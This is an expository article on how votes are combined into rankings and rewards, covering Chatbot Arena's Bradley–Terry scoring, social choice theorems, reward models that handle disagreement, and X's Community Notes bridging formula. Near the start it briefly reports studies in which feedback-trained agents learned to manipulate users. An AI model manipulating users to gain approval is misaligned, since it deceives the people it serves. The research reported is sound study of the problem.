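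Researchers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to write responses that a judge model couldn't distinguish from those of a particular user. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses records of 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users. Its simulator predicts from a person's history whether they will like, share, save or dislike the next item. A simulator based on someone's history could reproduce their tastes better than one based on a short character description.

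The agents trained in the main experiments were small models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than the leading assistants of 2026. Stronger models may resist harmful incentives better, or they may find subtler ways to exploit them. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test this. The closely related 2026 studies changed the task or the source of feedback instead of repeating the original experiments on current models. The percentages therefore apply only to the models tested. Even among these, Qwen and Llama sometimes changed in opposite directions after the same training.

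## What happens when conflicting votes become one score

Filters can catch some dishonest raters, but honest users will still disagree about what an agent should do. Developers often settle these disagreements without deliberately choosing a method. They pool everyone's choices, fit one Bradley–Terry score to each option and train the agent towards the highest score. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, ranks them with the same formula.

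### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, it later became a separate project called LMArena, and it is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform chooses which two models to pair and changes how often it picks each one as it adds and removes models.

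A Bradley–Terry fit then gives every model one rating. On 22 November 2026, the Arena (2026) text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up. On the usual chess scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the leader would beat the runner-up 51% of the time and the fifteenth-placed model 55% of the time. The gaps are so small that minor irregularities in the voting can change the order.

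Arena corrects for some of these quirks by adding terms to the formula. Since March 2026, it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier messages. The corrected formula has the form

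P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_left − r_right + γ · x)))

where x records whether a possible source of bias is present and the fit estimates its strength, γ. If two equally good models split the votes 55 to 45 in favour of the left-hand answer, γ comes out at 0.2, and the extra wins no longer raise anyone's rating. Arena corrects for style in the same way, with terms for differences in length and formatting. This treats a preference for longer answers as a bias, although some of the people who chose a long answer may have needed the detail.

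Developers can also train on Arena's votes. The site's founders announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they would release 100,000 votes for research. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that companies had unequal access to Arena's data, which lets those with more of it tune their models to the preferences of Arena's voters. It also reports that companies tested several versions in private and published only selected scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by about five points, the highest score will be about eight points too high on average, which is more than the current gap between first and second place.

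### One set of votes, two winners

Even when users vote honestly and accurately, the winner can depend on which pairs the site shows. Suppose 100 users compare three models, A, B and C. Sixty of them rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40 rank B first, C second and A third. If every user votes on every pair, A beats B by 60 to 40, A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0.

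A wins both of its contests, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. The scores are set so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When all pairs appear equally often, a higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the models by total wins. B has 140 wins (40 + 100), A has 120 (60 + 60) and C has 40. These totals are also the models' Borda counts, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

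With C's score set to 0, the fit gives A 1.24 and B 1.55. If the site instead shows A against B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, A gets 1.55 and B gets 1.24. The two models swap places even though the voters' preferences are the same.

| Contest | Actual votes | Predicted with equal exposure | Predicted with A–B shown ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% for A | 42% for A | 58% for A |
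| A against C | 60% for A | 78% for A | 82% for A |
| B against C | 100% for B | 82% for B | 78% for B |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three results, so the fit is only approximate, and it is most accurate for the pairs compared most often. In this example, A ranks first whenever more than half of all comparisons are between A and B.

The example also shows how adding a weaker copy of a model can raise that model's rank. All 100 users rank B and C next to each other, with B on top, so C could be a slightly worse version of B from the same company. With only A and B, A wins. Adding C gives B 100 wins over C, which puts B first. Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, calls such near-copies clones. One clone would matter much less among 427 models, but a chatbot often produces several similar answers to a prompt, and the effect could be larger among those answers.

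Voters can also manipulate the count by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of A's 60 supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 119 and A wins with 120. This would be hard to organise on Arena, where voters don't know which models they are judging, but easier in a community where everyone can see who wrote what.

### Votes that depend on something the model can't see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the link with the Borda count is general. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the voter's identity, the instructions a rater received or even the day of the week. When hidden context affects the votes, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, which is the Borda count.

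The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each option any score. Real reward models are trained on limited data and must generalise to texts nobody has voted on. Arena doesn't draw its pairs uniformly, so its ranking may not match the Borda count exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less often. This spares most users a small inconvenience but withholds information that a minority needs to afford college.

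The problem is that a vote records which option someone prefers but not how much they care. Two communities can cast exactly the votes in the A, B and C example and still have different best options. Here each user privately rates the options from 0 to 10:

| | 60 users rate A, B, C | 40 users rate A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 10, 4, 2 | 3, 6, 4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
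| Second community | 7, 6, 2 | 0, 10, 5 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

With equal exposure, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first in both communities. This is correct only for the second, because in the first A has a higher average and wins every contest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also identify a case where the fitted scores correctly rank the options by average benefit. This happens when hidden context only adds random variation that follows the same pattern for every option. That assumption may be reasonable for moods and accidental clicks, but it fails for the grant, because the information matters far more to some students than to others.

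### A fit can overrule a unanimous vote

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests standard reward learning against two basic requirements. The first, Pareto optimality, means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. The second, pairwise majority consistency, means that if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method should choose that ranking. In the A, B and C example, the fit breaks the second requirement because it returns B, A, C when majorities support the order A, B, C.

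Ge and colleagues prove that the usual methods can break both requirements when the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of an option's features, with fixed weights. They assume that each voter ranks all the options by a weighted sum too, but with their own weights. The result covers the Bradley–Terry fit and a broad family of similar methods, and it holds even when every pair appears equally often.

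Combining conflicting votes into one score can overrule a unanimous vote. Suppose answers differ only in how many examples and jokes they contain. Sixty users value each example at +3 and each joke at −1, while 40 users value each example at −1 and each joke at +1. Almost all the comparisons they see involve one extra example or one extra joke. Examples win 60% of their comparisons and jokes win 40%, so the fitted score gives each example a weight of about +0.41 and each joke about −0.41. All 100 users would vote for an answer with one example and two jokes over an answer with neither, because both groups value it at +1, but the score ranks it lower, at about −0.41 compared with 0.

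Now someone adds one example and two jokes to an answer. The 60 users gain 3 − 2 = 1 and the other 40 gain −1 + 2 = 1, so everybody prefers the new answer. The reward model scores it 0.41 lower than the old one because the votes didn't show that the first group cares three times as much about examples as about jokes.

A reward model that can give every option its own score can't contradict a unanimous vote, because the Borda count respects unanimity. But such a model can't score new text. Ge and colleagues argue that the linear case is relevant because a language model's reward is linear in the features its last layer receives, if those features stay fixed. Training often changes those features, so the proof doesn't show how often real reward models contradict unanimous votes.

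Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements, but they did not apply it to a language model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that can be run on real preference data. The algorithm broke the two requirements less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, but whether it can be extended to non-linear reward models is an open question.

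### How much welfare can the votes miss?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average benefit to the average benefit of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of the benefit they could have had.

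They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each option, and that the users' choices follow individual Bradley–Terry models:

P(user picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u is the user's benefit and β controls how consistently people choose what benefits them more. At β = 5, someone who gets 1 from x and 0 from y picks x 99.3% of the time. If the benefit from x is only 0.1, they pick it 62% of the time. The votes therefore contain some information about how much people care, unlike the votes in the A, B and C example. The results also assume unlimited comparisons and consider one prompt at a time.

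Even so, if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. To see why, suppose 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from option A and nothing from any other option. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every option except A. The minority almost always votes for A, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other options also tie with one another. The votes give no reason to choose A, yet its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each alternative.

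Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit for the Borda count, and so for a Bradley–Terry fit without other constraints, equal to the square of this number, or about 6.4 at β = 5. The true worst case for the Borda count lies between this number and its square.

The guarantee disappears when training also keeps the agent close to its starting point, as it usually does for language models. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In the researchers' example, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never produces. The fit scores the two remaining answers mainly by how they do against the popular one, and can put them in the wrong order. The agent then has to choose between those two. This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the agent tends to write, which is likely when developers train an agent on old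 forum votes.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion in all these settings. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in direct comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. It uses each pair's result separately, so showing one pair more often doesn't change the winner. In the A, B and C example, it always chooses A. But in the second community, it gives 40 users an option they rate at 0 and lowers the average from 7.6 to 4.2. Nash learning can therefore do worse than the Borda count in a particular case, even though it has the best guarantee.

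The results also apply to Arena. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than another model. They are particularly concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the distortion has no upper limit under some uneven ways of choosing pairs. These are worst cases, and they did not estimate how far Arena's actual ranking departs from average usefulness.

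### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, applies to rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted a rule that produced a consistent order for every possible set of rankings. If everyone preferred A to B, the collective ranking had to place A above B. Its order of A and B could depend only on how people ranked those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all these conditions. The theorem is often taken more broadly to mean that no fair way of combining preferences exists.

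The Borda count breaks the last condition, because adding C changed the order of A and B even though nobody changed their opinion of either. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that designers generally have to relax this condition to avoid dictatorships and vetoes. Relaxing it leaves many rules to choose from.

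Three respectable voting rules can choose three different winners from the same votes, as Conitzer and colleagues show in an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C because it has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest result, A's one-vote win over B, and picks B.

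Arrow's theorem doesn't show that these rules are equally good, or that they often go wrong in practice. It also doesn't cover methods that use reliable measurements of how strongly people feel. A thumbs-up doesn't reliably measure this, because people use the button differently.

### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions reflected in the scores of seven openly available reward models with those of real people. Some of the data came from 493 questions in American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely these matched each group's answers, on a scale from 0 (complete mismatch) to 1 (perfect match).

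The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group. On a second data set, drawn from people who had talked to chatbots, the match with all participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the model. But the models tended to match the same groups best. Their rankings of the groups in the American surveys had an average correlation of 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. The match was closest for people from the American South and people with less formal education, and weaker for some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

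The method may explain part of this pattern. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, so it will look closest to the most divided group. A group could therefore match better than one with firm shared views just because its members disagree. Elle's results also don't show whether the differences came from the raters, the way their votes were combined or the underlying language models.

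Elle also found that some of the reward models gave higher scores to stereotyped answers, and found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer the models away from their biases. If instructions can't do this, adding a sentence such as "answer as this group would" is not a reliable substitute for changing how the model learns from disagreement.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts an average score, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is then

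P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. A large spread warns the developer that something missing from the data may be affecting the votes.

The researchers tested this on a public data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They didn't give the reward models the instruction behind each comparison. In the version with averages and spreads, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers combined the two sets, so the method had detected the hidden conflict.

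They then used the range to make the reward more cautious. They gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. Another version predicted the probability of each of several possible scores. It favoured the harmful answer in 32.1% of cases when judged by its average, but in only 13.4% when judged by the lowest 1% of its range. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

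Judging an answer by its lowest scores makes sense when those scores come from people who noticed a danger. But it also gives a few critics something close to a veto, even if they merely dislike the answer's politics. The estimated range of scores also depends partly on the formula the developers chose, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) aim to protect minorities directly in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a single reward fits a group worse the more distinctive its preferences are and the smaller its share of the data. In one of their tests, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A small language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

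The method developed by Chakraborty and colleagues starts without information about who belongs to which group. It fits several reward models, assigns feedback to whichever one predicts it best, refits the models and repeats. It then trains the agent to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In tests on two language models, one with 7 billion parameters, they report better results than earlier methods.

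Choosing the option that is best for the worse-off group can lower the average score. In the first community from the earlier table, option A gives the worse-off group a 3 and option B gives it a 4. The method would choose B, although A's average is 7.2 and B's is 4.8. The method also has to compare one group's rewards with another's. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developers must decide what counts as equally badly off.

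The method gives the worst-off group great influence whatever its motives, so mistaking trolls for a minority would do more harm than it would under an ordinary average. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the method stays fair when a minority supplies little of the data, and proposes letting the groups' reward models share part of what they learn.

### Separate models and explicit voting rules

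Developers can avoid some of these compromises by giving each group its own model. In the A, B and C example, 60 users would get A and 40 would get B, so everyone would have their first choice. Cobot went further and learned a separate policy for each user, but most users gave too little feedback for their policies to become distinctive. Conitzer and colleagues point out that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals could come into conflict. Separate models also don't work when there can be only one output, such as a public notice that everybody reads.

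For those cases, Conitzer and colleagues recommend choosing a voting rule openly. In one proposal, several people rank the same answers, a chosen rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate an answer. Developers then combine the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the population, so that groups who rarely vote still count.

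An explicit rule lets designers choose which failures to avoid. If three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by falsely reporting a 0, but the median, or middle rating, stays at 6. Designers worried about near-copies, or clones, can choose a rule that clones don't affect. They may not have to give up the Bradley–Terry formula, because *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that earlier research found a way to weight the comparisons so that clones don't change the result.

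No technical test can determine which failure matters most. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes the task as establishing fair principles for including people's different values. Someone has to choose those principles and defend them to those who are outvoted.

Explicit rules for combining votes also require several people to rate the same answer, which doesn't happen enough in most communities and rarely happens among users of a chat assistant. Predicted ratings can fill the gaps, but simulated users have been poor at predicting what a particular person will like. On Community Notes, many people rate the same note, so X can apply an explicit rule to real votes. The rule, called bridging, favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

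## How Community Notes scores a note that divides its raters

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to posts that may be misleading. Users write the notes, and other users' ratings determine which ones X shows. The system began in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

An early version of Community Notes required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers found coordinated users could abuse this rule. A large group could also get a misleading note approved if it fitted the group's beliefs. The Twitter team therefore replaced the rule with bridging.

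### Raters, ratings and statuses

To join, a user needs an account that is at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. New contributors can only rate notes. As *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains, they can write notes once their rating score reaches 5. The score goes up when their rating of a note matches its eventual status and down when it doesn't.

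Contributors rate a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the program records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Every note starts as Needs More Ratings, visible only to contributors. If it becomes Currently Rated Helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post. If it becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful, X collapses it, and even contributors have to click to read it. The status can change as more ratings arrive, but X normally locks it after two weeks.

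*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed X's public data from January 2021 to December 2025, in which about 1.3 million people gave 184 million ratings to 2.2 million notes. The busiest 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings. Raters choose what to rate, and they returned to notes on the same people's posts much more often than they would have by chance.

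### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The algorithm predicts each rating with the formula

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The four terms are:

- μ, the baseline, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful
- i_u, the rater's leniency, which is positive for someone who likes most notes
- i_n, the note's helpfulness score
- f_u · f_n, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint, which raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs

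A film service could use the same formula to recommend films that suit each viewer's taste. Community Notes instead uses it to estimate how much of a note's approval comes from shared viewpoints, then sets that part aside and judges the note by i_n.

The program infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone. It starts with provisional values for all the terms, then repeatedly compares the predicted ratings with the real ones and adjusts the values to reduce the squared errors. If Dana and Eli keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes, the errors shrink when their viewpoints have opposite signs. Farah may never have rated a note that Dana rated, but if she usually agrees with Eli, her viewpoint gets the same sign as his. *Community Notes by X*, an explanatory post, points out that the algorithm discovers a left–right division this way that its designers didn't program into it. The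 signs are arbitrary, so +1 could stand for either side.

The program has very little data to work with. With 1.3 million raters and 2.2 million notes, almost 3 trillion ratings are possible, and contributors have supplied about one in 15,500 of them. The program ignores the missing ratings instead of counting them as disapproval, which means that many different sets of values can explain the ratings it has.

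Suppose only people with a viewpoint of +1 rated a note, and they all gave it a 1. If the baseline is 0.3 and the raters are neither lenient nor strict, the other terms must add up to the remaining 0.7. The note could be very helpful (i_n = 0.7), purely partisan (f_n = 0.7) or anything in between, and the ratings can't show which.

Penalties on the square of each term determine how the algorithm divides approval between helpfulness and viewpoint. X's documentation sets the penalty at 0.15 for the baseline, leniency and helpfulness terms but only 0.03, a fifth as much, for the viewpoints. The total penalty is smallest when the 0.7 is split into a helpfulness score of about 0.12 and a viewpoint of about 0.58. With equal penalties, the helpfulness score would be 0.35. The heavier penalty on helpfulness makes the algorithm treat one-sided approval as mostly partisan until people on the other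 side approve too. Penalties also pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so two or three enthusiastic raters can't produce an extreme score.

### Two notes with ten raters each

Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all the raters are equally lenient, and each note has ratings from eight people with a viewpoint of +1 and two with a viewpoint of −1. The example ignores the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

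| | Note X | Note Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the eight | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the two | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.50 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score, i_n | 0.20 | 0.45 |

For Note X, the formula has to satisfy two equations:

- the eight raters: 1 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n
- the two raters: 0 = 0.3 + i_n − f_n

Adding the two equations for Note X gives 1 = 0.6 + 2 · i_n, so i_n is 0.20 and f_n is 0.50. For Note Y, the average rating is 0.75 on both sides, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. Note Y therefore has the higher helpfulness score, even though Note X has a higher plain average.

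In this example, the helpfulness score is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus 0.3, so the size of each side makes no difference. If another 800 people with a viewpoint of +1 gave Note X a 1, its plain average would rise to almost 1 but its helpfulness score would stay at 0.20. The Borda count, by contrast, adds up everyone's votes, so a larger group has more influence.

Each rater on the smaller side has more influence on the score. If one of the two opponents of Note X changed a rating from 0 to 1, the score would rise from 0.20 to 0.45. If one of the eight supporters changed a rating from 1 to 0, the score would fall only to about 0.14.

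A note can bridge two sides even if only one is enthusiastic about it. If everyone on one side rates it 1 and ratings on the other side average 0.40, the note scores 0.40, the basic threshold for showing a note.

### Thresholds and safeguards

X's documentation gives 0.40 as the basic threshold for Helpful status, so Note Y would pass and Note X would not. For Not Helpful status, the score must fall below −0.05 − 0.8 × |f_n|, where |f_n| is the absolute value of the note's viewpoint. A neutral note needs a score below −0.05, while one as partisan as Note X needs a score below −0.45. This makes it harder for one side to get its opponents' notes collapsed.

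A note also needs a minimum number of ratings. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) put the minimum for scoring at five. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system for X, put the effective minimum for Helpful status at ten.

X has added other rules to the basic formula. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a simpler route to Not Helpful status. A note qualifies if at least three people on each side have rated it, neither side's average is above 0.4, and the midpoint of the two averages is no higher than 0.3. Under another rule in the same document, a note needs a higher score, and may be blocked completely, if many of the raters who mark it "incorrect" are people the algorithm did not predict would do so.

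According to X's *Contributor scores*, the algorithm also gives more weight to raters who are good at identifying notes that different sides will find helpful or unhelpful. Ratings generally count towards this record only if the rater gave them before the note received a status, so nobody can build a good record by copying the published result. But a sincere rater who is often in the minority can lose influence, which was also a problem with the filters for BlenderBot's raters. The viewpoint term reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because it explains only disagreements that follow the main division between raters.

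As another safeguard, X holds every note for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies as Helpful so that more ratings can arrive. A separate model predicts whether the note will later lose this status, using information such as how each side has rated it and whether the ratings came in a burst. If the model predicts that it will, X can extend the delay to 180 minutes. The main formula still determines the note's final status.

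X also checks population-sampled ratings, which come from contributors it selects rather than from people who found the note themselves. A group that organises to rate a particular note can't choose to be in that sample, so a large difference between the two sets of ratings would be a warning sign.

### Do the chosen notes inform people?

Wojcik and colleagues developed the formula using data from the pilot's first 45 weeks, when 7,544 raters in the United States gave 160,677 ratings to 15,368 notes. They tried several kinds of algorithm and kept the one that did best. They tested mainly by surveying Twitter users. Some said whether a random note was helpful. Others saw a potentially misleading post, with or without its note, and said how far they agreed with statements summarising the post's claims.

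People of different political views found the notes chosen by bridging helpful, and the method did better on this measure than the old 84% rule. The notes also made people less likely to agree with misleading claims, by about as much as journalists' fact-checks had in other recent studies. Because the survey asked people about their politics directly, it tested the method without relying on the algorithm's own viewpoint scale.

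When Twitter used the algorithm on the live site, people who saw the notes were significantly less likely to share the posts. Wojcik and colleagues all worked for Twitter, but later studies by other researchers were also favorable. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. They also cite a study in which reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and raised by 103% the odds that the author would delete the post.

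The accuracy figure covers one medical subject with plenty of published research to cite, so it may not apply to political notes. The drop in reposts begins only when the note appears. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, a report by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its Helpful note. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, reducing the rest by 46% lowers the total by only about 9%.

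*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that X began piloting a new way to combine ratings in November 2025, after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly.

### Most notes never appear

X shows only a small share of the notes that people write. In the data that Nudo and colleagues used, about 7% of notes (152,565 of 2.2 million) had Helpful status. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 8.9% of the notes people wrote between September 2025 and March 2026 reached that status, and that most notes never received enough ratings.

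A shortage of ratings explains only some of the undecided notes. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, 54% of the notes with Needs More Ratings status had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had reached the effective minimum of ten and were still undecided. Among notes written by people that had either received a status or collected at least ten ratings, 10.4% were Helpful, 9.0% were Not Helpful, and about four in five remained undecided.

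Many undecided notes may be poor or unnecessary, so the 7% doesn't measure how many good notes X loses. More ratings help a note that both sides would like but too few people have seen, but they alone would not help a note like Note X, whose score stays the same however many people on one side support it.

### Topics that are easy to settle

Because bridging measures agreement, it favours notes on subjects where people can agree. Suppose a politician makes a false claim and a correct note gets an average rating of 1 from opponents but only 0.3 from supporters. Its score is 0.35, so X doesn't show it. A note pointing out that a photograph of a flood is old could easily get 0.8 from both sides and a score of 0.50. The formula would also pass a false note if enough people on both sides found it helpful.

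De and colleagues cite research showing that notes skew toward topics that are easier to fact-check. ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. In its sample of high-engagement false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% had a note. The speed at which false claims spread during a disaster probably contributed too.

The most extensive evidence comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They compared 1.9 million notes and their 135 million ratings with data on political ideology in 13 countries. They conclude that the system shows too few notes on polarising content because it requires notes to have support across the political divide.

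Lowering the threshold would let more of these notes appear but weaken the requirement for support from both sides. At a threshold of 0.20, a note could appear with full approval from one side and none from the other, as Note X would. The platform could instead use professional fact-checkers for disputes where agreement is unlikely, but users who distrust the fact-checkers might reject their verdicts. A post without a note may still be false, which matters most just before an election.

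### Divisions that one axis misses

The formula gives each rater a single viewpoint number. This works best if one division, such as left against right, explains most disagreements. But people who agree about taxes may disagree about a war, a religious dispute or a football club.

An average of 0.75 on both sides, like Note Y's, could mean that everybody mildly approved of the note, or that most raters fully approved and the rest rejected it. Suppose a larger note of the same kind has 80 raters at +1 and 20 at −1. Sixty of the 80 and 15 of the 20 give it a 1, while the other 25 people give it a 0. Both sides still average 0.75 and the score is still 0.45. If those 25 are all the raters from one small country that the note is about, the note has bridged the left–right division even though every rater from that country rejected it.

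X has partly addressed this by running several models. The Core model covers places where Community Notes is well established, such as the United States, and the Expansion model covers places where it launched more recently. Separate topic models use only the ratings on one subject, so a rater can have one viewpoint in the Core model and another in the model for a particular war. The note about the small country might fail if a topic model detected the national division.

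The topic models cover other divisions better, but each still has only one viewpoint axis and less data for finding it. According to X's documentation, the Core model is fitted in two rounds, and between them it drops raters who lack a record of identifying notes that bridge viewpoints. The topic models skip this filter because it would remove too many ratings. If a note otherwise qualifies but the topic model's result is still too uncertain, X gives the note more time to collect ratings.

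### Coordinated raters

A note needs approval from both sides, so a group can suppress it by withholding approval on just one. If two more people with a viewpoint of −1 give Note Y a 0, that side's average falls to 0.375 and the note's score falls to about 0.26. The same two ratings from the larger side would lower the score only to about 0.38, which is also below the threshold.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an attempt to get a note voted down. An account named Shadow of Ezra made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it became Helpful about three hours after its author proposed it. The account then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note as not helpful. The note lost its Helpful status after about a day. Researchers found at least twenty other cases in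 which this channel or another urged its subscribers to rate notes. The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it, because notes also lose Helpful status when ordinary ratings arrive.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on artificial ratings and found that bad raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted when they made up 5–20% of all raters. The algorithm also suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes when raters showed ordinary bias, such as favouring their own side. The exact figures depend on how closely the artificial raters resemble real ones.

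Nudo and colleagues tested the influence of the busiest real raters by removing them and rerunning X's published algorithm. Without the ten busiest, 4,587 of the 152,565 Helpful notes, or 3%, lost that status. When 10,000 raters were removed, about 0.8% of the total, only 69% of the notes marked Not Helpful in either the original run or the new one were marked Not Helpful in both.

This shows that many decisions depend on ratings from a few people, but not that those people manipulate the system. The notes that lost Helpful status had needed those raters' ratings to appear. The researchers reopened notes that X would have locked, which makes the results look less stable than they are in practice. They also didn't compare their results with those from removing the same number of ratings at random, so some of the change may come from having less data.

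The busiest tenth of raters were also more politically polarised than the rest, judging by how they rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. Bridging relies on agreement between people from opposing sides, so this polarisation isn't necessarily harmful. It becomes harmful if these raters reject accurate notes about their own side, or if their choice of posts determines which notes get enough ratings.

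X's delay gives the algorithm time to detect a burst of ratings, and weighting ratings by each rater's record makes new accounts less useful to someone coordinating ratings. Both measures work less well against established contributors who rate honestly until a particular note matters to them. Nudo and colleagues suggest that X could limit how much each person's activity counts. A strict limit would reduce the influence of any small group, but it would also discard ratings from the people who supply most of them, so more notes would fall short of the ten ratings they need.

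## AI writers that learn from Community Notes ratings

X uses the helpfulness score to decide which notes to show, but the same number could also train a writer. In June 2025, a group of university researchers and members of X's Community Notes team proposed doing this with language models. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Language models would write notes alongside people, but only people would rate them. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, in which the feedback comes from scientific citations.)

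### Predicting how different people would rate a note

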